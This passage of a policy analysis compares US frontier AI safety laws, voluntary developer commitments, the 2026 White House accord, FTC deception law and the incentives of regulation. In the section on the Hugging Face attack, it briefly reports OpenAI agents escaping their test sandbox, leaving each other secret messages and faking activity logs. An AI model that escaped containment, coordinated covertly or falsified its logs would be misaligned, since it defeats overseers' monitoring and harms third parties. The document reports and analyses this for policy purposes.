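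The table compares these bills with New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The attorney general handles enforcement in each state.

| Law | Main duty | Who it covers | Largest penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with a yearly audit | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Audits and fines from 1 January 2026 |
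| SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same computing threshold, with full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | Write a safety protocol and follow it | Developers that spend at least $100 million on training | $10 million, then $30 million | 90 days after signing |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Revenue threshold close to California's | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
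| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Developers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring and lending | $20,000 per violation | February 2026, later June 2026, but never took effect |

For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, SB 1047's maximum fine would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. But those fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 has no such condition, so California can fine a company for ignoring its own framework before any harm or imminent threat arises. But SB 53 provides only the fine, while SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court for damages or an order to change the company's conduct.

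Despite the concessions in SB 53, three industry associations still opposed the bill after the final amendments unless lawmakers changed it further, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). They thanked Wiener for the improvements but complained that the bill covered too few companies, because a small developer can build a dangerous model. Newsom's own researchers had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, yet the last round of amendments raised the revenue threshold fivefold. Whatever their motives, the associations were right that such a threshold leaves a gap.

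In New York, IBM and Meta argued that the RAISE Act would burden small developers. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models, as PYMNTS reported. The amended law does not take effect until January 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

Colorado's law concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk, but it is the clearest American example of one concession following another. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 while lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department were pending. The original never took effect, so nobody learned how companies would have responded. Critics of relaxed deals would expect this sequence, but the lawsuits may also explain it, since a legislature that fears losing in court may retreat regardless of what it conceded earlier.

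### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without special safeguards. OpenAI had itself classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework calls for safeguards to stop models with that classification from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

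OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if a model also has "long-range autonomy" (the ability to work independently for extended periods). Its tests had found no such autonomy, but the company conceded that it has no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is publicly known, the office has not brought a case over the allegation.

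Good faith would not be a complete defence for OpenAI, because SB 53's exemption for honest mistakes covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework. A prosecutor would find it harder to establish what the framework required, since the company that wrote it also claims to know what it meant. SB 1047 would have made this easier by requiring each safety protocol to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework. This may weaken enforcement more than the smaller fine does, because a prosecutor must prove a breach before collecting any fine.

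### An attack that the state did not have to hear about

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A broader category covers catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

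One further category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles deception. But the law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the test OpenAI was running as falling under this exception. The exception could be read more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. METR published its findings after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the logs.

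Wiener believes SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have covered the attack. The bill's text gives his view some support, because it listed a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a type of safety incident. Under SB 53, the public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

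### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from dangerous models during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

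Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counts each misleading statement to each user as a separate violation.

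The concessions in SB 53 did not prevent this lawsuit, because the law expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. California could therefore relax its new AI law and still use its old ones. This is some of the best American evidence that a regulator can keep leverage after relaxing requirements, though the leverage came from laws outside the deal. Using those laws is also slow and uncertain, because a judge has to decide whether a test that goes wrong can be a public nuisance, and the allegations are still unproven.

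California sued OpenAI even though it had a lot to lose financially and might have been expected to settle for a promise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the AI industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus.

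Other states also pursued OpenAI. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama subpoenaed the company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over records that SB 53 would not have required it to report.

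### A $1 million fine and $17 billion of revenue

Supporters of narrow laws point out that before 2026 a developer could drop its safety framework without breaking any American law. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 is also a little unfair, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 and the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all.

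A narrow law can also be strengthened later. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but its leaders called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. But the annual recommendations to the legislature, which start in January 2027, are required to cover only which models and developers fall under the law. They need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the July attack. The legislature can amend that definition at any time, but it would have to do so on its own initiative.

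Critics reply that the fine is too small to influence the companies it covers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. If a safety test delayed a new model by two weeks, and the model would have raised revenue by 1%, the delay would cost the company about $26 million in revenue. The state would have to prove 26 separate violations, each at the $1 million maximum, to take that much away, and the prospect of those fines would offset the gain only if the company were certain of getting caught.

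Revenue is not profit, and a model released two weeks late may still earn most of what it would have earned. Even so, the critics are clearly right about the fine alone. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion for a company earning at this rate.

The calculation leaves out sanctions that may matter more to a large developer. A court order can force it to rebuild its test environments, and a lawsuit can make its internal messages public. Business customers and government agencies may hesitate to buy from a company that a state has found in breach of a safety law. SB 53 also lets employees who work on these risks sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, and a judge can order a temporary remedy during the case. A proven breach also gives legislators a reason to pass a stricter law. Most of these sanctions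 depend on someone finding the breach, so the loss of the audit requirement weakens them too.

### Why preemption removes a fallback

A stricter law is a threat only if some government can still pass one. In the United States, any state can do so if Congress does nothing. Preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter, would take that option away from the states at once.

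Suppose a developer thinks California, New York and Congress each have a 20% chance of passing a stricter law in the next two years. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that at least one passes such a law is 49%. If Congress bars the states from acting, only Congress could pass one, and the chance falls to 20%. In the simple model of a threatened law, this lowers the strictest terms the firm would accept from about 0.70 to 0.45. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because states copy each other and so their decisions are not independent. Still, a single willing state legislature can matter a great deal, because a company that sells the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rule.

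The case for preemption is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. A better argument is that a single national rule would let Congress promise developers stable terms, which no state can do.

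### From a freeze on state laws to a federal floor

Congress first considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it makes keeping one more expensive, so it can weaken the threat of state legislation even where the Justice Department never sues.

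In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties that state attorneys general could still enforce. Fines would have been up to $1 million per day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the minimum protections set by existing state legislation into a federal maximum.

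The three-year limit made this concession partly revocable, since the states would have recovered their powers unless Congress renewed the freeze. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state that found a gap in the federal rules in the first year would have had to wait two more to close it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. In several ways, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than SB 53:

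- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their frameworks.
- A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- A company with only $50 million in revenue over three years could count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time.
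- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California made some of its most damaging concessions in these areas. Under this clause, it could not restore the audits it dropped from SB 53 or widen the definition that left out the Hugging Face attack. The bill does not define "new", so it is unclear whether the duties already in SB 53 would survive. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 sets no end date.

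States would keep some means of enforcement. The bill preserves laws that apply to businesses generally, which would probably protect a suit like Bonta's, although OpenAI might argue that an order to accept outside audits amounts to a new obligation. State attorneys general could also sue over breaches of the bill's rules on independent assessment. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended, so a federal government reluctant to punish a developer could delay the state's case.

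Whether a state should accept this bargain depends on how likely the federal government is to use its new powers. If it enforces the law vigorously, the audits and emergency orders would be worth more than a state's right to add rules later, but otherwise the states would have given up their best way of responding. The bill also lets Commerce officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so they could exempt more companies without a vote, but extending the law to more companies would require a new act of Congress.

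On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let any state law survive if it protects people more than the federal one. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

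A federal floor would preserve the fallback almost completely, since California could still pass something like SB 1047. But it would also remove much of what the industry wanted from a federal law. A developer that would accept federal audits in exchange for a single set of national rules has less reason to accept them if every state can still add its own. The revised bill may therefore be better for enforcement but harder to pass.

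### How the midterms changed the threat

Democrats won a House majority of at least 259 to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 in the November 2026 elections. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The party's incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies.

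A developer that won concessions in 2025 now faces a greater threat of a stricter law than it did when it made the deal. An accident and an election restored the threat, although critics of relaxed deals tend to assume that a regulator's threat only weakens after a concession. In the model of non-binding agreements, this makes a developer more willing to keep the terms it accepted, because breaking them would bring on a stricter law.

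California did not plan this, though, and no regulator can count on an accident to make its threat credible again. The state also kept the benefit only because Congress had rejected the moratorium. If the Senate had approved it in 2025, California probably could not have changed its law in response to the Hugging Face attack until 2035.

The threat of a strict federal law is still limited. Trump, whose administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments from developers, can veto a stricter law, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him. With 56 senators, they also need Republican votes to end a filibuster, which lets the minority block most bills. The election has probably reduced the chance of broad preemption more than it has raised the chance of a strict national law.

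States can move sooner because their attorneys general can open investigations without a new AI law. Democrats won those offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, but the change of party may matter less than it seems, since the Republican attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama had already acted against OpenAI in August. Developers therefore face pressure from both parties, and a company that expects one of them to protect it from enforcement would be taking a considerable risk.

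## Voluntary commitments by AI developers, their terms and what followed

AI developers made voluntary safety commitments before any American state had a frontier AI law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking them, so a company that ignored them risked little more than embarrassment.

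### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

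Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They had promised to protect unreleased weights through cybersecurity, checks on insiders and limits on access. This was one of the more important promises, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

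A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of security measures, but the company may still have had them. Only one of the eight commitments committed companies to publishing anything, and companies have good reason to hide their defences from thieves. Some signatories largely do not develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect. Secrecy explains less of the other low scores. The companies had also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, and a reward works only if people know about it. Half of the companies scored zero on that promise too, and the average was 34%.

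Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got the points even though they make no such models. Excluding that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

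The scores also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company reported what its model can do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties, arguing that states keep them most easily when the terms require little change.

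For the first seven signatories, the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. A company that never released such a model could therefore meet every commitment without taking any action.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as evidence of compliance, and suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after signing. Both changes would make breaches easier to detect without requiring penalties. Under the 2023 terms, researchers had to read hundreds of company documents to find breaches.

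### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to a group of governments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

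In 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks. That is not much higher than the average score on the White House commitments, but it is better evidence of compliance, because a promise to publish cannot be kept privately. The other eight companies clearly broke their commitment, and no government punished them.

The frameworks that companies did publish became useful to regulators later, when California required large developers to publish one and follow it. A voluntary promise can therefore give a legislature a starting point for a law. But the promise not to develop too dangerous a model is much harder to test, because each company chose its own thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

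### A White House accord without a penalty

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord closely follows the 2023 agreement. Unlike that agreement, it followed a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped from the environments built to contain them.

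*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord has four layers of control but set no dates for any of them. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to in December | Date |
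|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Announce a process for setting up controls, then have minimum standards in place | 31 December 2026, then 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim to" have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

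Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it includes no consequence for a company that ignores it. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and he judges the accord by the same standard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that nobody can prove such a statement false. They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly about standards.

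The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is worded more firmly in some places than in others. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The larger problem is that the accord does not define the commitment. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* note that it never explains "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing.

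The December deadlines partly solve this problem, because anyone can find out in January whether a company has missed the deadline to hire an auditor. But the deadlines mostly concern whether a team or an auditor exists, so a company could meet them by hiring an auditor and giving it very little to examine. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because a company that only promised to aim for a date can miss it without breaking the promise.

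The auditor also works for the company it audits. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Without that change, officials may learn of a serious finding only if the company tells them.

The threat of legislation behind the accord is also weak, at least in Washington. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, but Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that nobody in government was contemplating this in the near future. He expects companies to comply mainly because they want the public to trust their products. Martin doubts that this is enough, because he thinks companies will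 move money and staff towards safety only when another dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable.

Even a binding follow-up to voluntary commitments may not last. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary promises would not be enough, so it added an executive order. Trump revoked the order. The companies' promises remained, but the government could not enforce them.

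### How a broken promise could become a deception case

The accord may still have some legal force through an older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Mehta argues that a company which publicly commits to something and then fails to do it may be deceiving the public. A case of this kind would go through several steps:

1. A company makes a public statement about its conduct, such as that an independent auditor checks its safety controls.
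2. The FTC shows that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers.
3. The FTC shows that the statement mattered, meaning that it was likely to affect whether people bought or used the product.
4. The FTC obtains an order, through a settlement or in court. The order forbids the deception and may require outside assessments for many years.
5. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count separately.

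The FTC usually cannot fine a company at the fourth step, so after a first breach the company faces little more than legal fees and the burden of the order. The penalty for later violating the order may also be small. A company that went a year without an independent auditor its order required might owe about $19 million, which Anthropic earned in about two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

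Penalties grow much larger when a court could count each affected customer as a violation. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The case shows deception law can eventually produce a fine that a large company notices. But the fine took seven years and a second round of misconduct, and AI developers may release many generations of models in that time.

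Deception would be easier to prove for some parts of the accord than for others. A false claim to have hired an auditor is simple to disprove, but whether controls are "robust" is mostly a matter of opinion, and failing to hold a meeting that the company only aimed to hold is hardly deception. If a company meant a promise when it made it and later announced a change of plan, the FTC would struggle to show that it had misled anyone. The people misled must also be customers. Hugging Face's losses came from an attack by OpenAI's escaped agents and did not depend on its having believed OpenAI's safety claims.

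The FTC might bring such a case, though its willingness is uncertain. In July 2025 the administration told it to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the agency had become less interested in what AI products can do but would still pursue companies that lie about them. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* draws the same distinction. Breaking a safety promise is the second kind of conduct, which the FTC still pursues.

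In a draft policy of July 2026, the FTC proposed using deception law more broadly, arguing that a company may deceive customers by secretly steering a model's answers away from accuracy. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this theory fairly aggressive. It relies on customers' unstated expectations of a model, so a case based on a written and signed promise would require a less aggressive reading of the law.

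In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. The agency wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Lawyers would need both kinds of document to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A subpoena is an early step and may not lead to an order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House task force on AI, whose members met the accord's signatories in December.

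State attorneys general enforce laws similar to those Ferguson enforces, and eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October over alleged consumer protection violations. A developer on good terms with federal officials may still have to defend its safety claims in state court.

Like SB 53, deception law gives a company a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words. A company that never signed the accord does not risk a deception claim over its terms. Regulators can limit this incentive by requiring every developer to make certain specific statements.

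### The terms developers ask for

Developers have their own reasons for weakening a promise or supporting a law. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove a commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that pausing while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe, and that binding itself alone made little sense in such a fast race.

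The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But a commitment to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped this one before it had stopped a model. Dropping it is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic had made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Letting companies revise their commitments therefore weakens enforcement, though some revision is necessary because the field changes so quickly. One remedy would be to apply a new version only to models whose training has not begun, so that a company could not relax a rule just as a model was about to break it.

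Developers can also stay flexible by keeping two sets of commitments. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can enforce only the framework a company publishes under the law. A company can therefore put the commitments it is least likely to breach in that framework and keep the ambitious ones in a document it can change without legal risk.

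Anthropic still makes safety decisions that cost it money. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would stop altogether if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The delay is better evidence of good intentions than a promise that costs nothing. But Anthropic alone decides when to delay and when to resume, so regulators have no leverage over either decision.

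The reasons Anthropic gave in February are also reasons to request similar duties for rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the most effective way to slow development is to regulate every American frontier company, including those that would not cooperate voluntarily. Extending duties to rivals can strengthen enforcement considerably. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million directly and another $30 million in customers lost to rivals that skip it, while the expected penalty for skipping it is $20 million. The developer will break a rule that binds it alone. If the rule also binds its rivals, and they obey, the cost falls to $10 million and the developer complies without a larger penalty.

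If developers make their promises conditional on what their rivals do, one company's refusal releases all the others. When developers ask for their rivals to be bound too, regulators should therefore extend the duty to everyone rather than write an escape clause into a voluntary deal.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that strict industry-wide rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors, which cannot afford them as easily. Anthropic's proposals partly address this objection. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company proposed in June 2026 that federal duties apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those limits would exempt most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company that managed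 to build a dangerous model cheaply.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

Breaches of a numerical threshold would be easier to prove than breaches of a promise of robust controls, so the proposal could strengthen enforcement if the number tracked danger well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. European carmakers faced a similar target for carbon dioxide, and their laboratory results improved much faster than emissions on the road. The proposal also does not say who would decide whether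 a company's safeguards are adequate. If the companies decide among themselves, a regulator gains little from the agreement.

Competition law restricts what companies may discuss, which makes it hard for them to agree on limits, so Amodei asked the government in September to waive antitrust restrictions for joint safety work. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Ferguson responded by questioning the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported.

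An antitrust waiver could help or harm enforcement, depending on its terms. In the pollution experiment by Suter and colleagues, groups that could talk met their target almost every time, while most groups that couldn't never did. But companies meeting privately could also agree on a low standard or jointly refuse a regulator's terms. The government could reduce that danger by limiting the waiver to safety work, sending officials to the meetings, and penalizing any company that breaks its safety commitments by cancelling its waiver.

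The FTC could not offer protection from antitrust suits alone, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also bring them, so Congress would have to pass an exemption. Martin suggests that Trump's signature on the accord might be read as a signal that federal officials will not object to joint safety work. But a signal is worse for both sides than a law, because a company cannot rely on it in court and the government has nothing definite to take away.

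Developers also want to know exactly what the law requires. Anthropic's June proposal is fairly precise, with risk reports at least every six months, 15 days to report a serious security incident, and a deadline for hiring an independent evaluator. Such precise terms strengthen enforcement, as do the reporting deadlines in the EU's code. But companies may also seek certainty by asking for immunity from lawsuits if they follow the rules. Such immunity could have blocked California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

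Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law and argues that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for carelessness. He also wants the law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, which would preserve state law as a fallback. The trade group CCIA wants a single national rulebook, which would weaken enforcement by removing that fallback. Anthropic's position is therefore better for regulators than the industry's usual one.

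The rest of Amodei's plan would add to a regulator's powers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails
- outside evaluators working inside each company
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
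- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further

The power to block a model is probably the most valuable of these, since refusing a release is easier than reversing one. The waiting period would also be relatively easy to enforce if the regulator knew when a company had finished a model and what the company was using it for. The risk assessments look weaker. thezvi supports them but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company would find hard to evade. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks the whole plan is too mild and wants to ban AI that humans cannot control.

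Anthropic's plan is not a commitment, so the company would not have to support a bill that Congress had weakened or accept every clause of one it had made stricter. But the plan does make it harder for Anthropic to argue later that independent tests or a power to block models are unworkable.

Governments grant developers' requests for confidentiality more readily than any other. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers voluntarily let federal agencies test new models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that any testing is subject to rules on nondisclosure and intellectual property. Such rules don't affect enforcement if the officials who see the evidence can also act on it, but they weaken it when publicity is the only penalty, as with most voluntary commitments, because people can't criticise a company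 for a failure they don't know about.

In a more important concession, the final text of the same order gave agencies up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in earlier drafts, after lobbying by industry and Trump's adviser David Sacks. If testers who had not yet found a dangerous capability had a 50% chance of finding it in each 30-day period, they would find it 50% of the time in 30 days and 88% of the time in 90. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could cooperate without delaying a release. More companies may therefore take part, but the government will learn less about each model.

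### Britain's plan to agree on principles before passing a law

Governments can relax their demands to win over other governments as well as companies. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 signatories issued a declaration that concentrated on safety. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk describes as closer to the Trump administration's position. A declaration of this kind places no obligations on companies that they could breach.

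Britain now wants firmer commitments, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

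Putting the talks first weakens Britain's threat of legislation while they last. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise to the British government now has less reason to fear a law soon, and an impatient company gives less weight to a law that would come later. The talks could also lead to further delay, since a government that is still negotiating principles can always argue that a domestic bill would be premature.

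Burnham's choice has a reasonable defence. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, and a developer that disliked a British law could release its models there later or not at all. Rules shared by several large economies would be much harder to avoid. They would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety measures, which Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning its commitment to pause.

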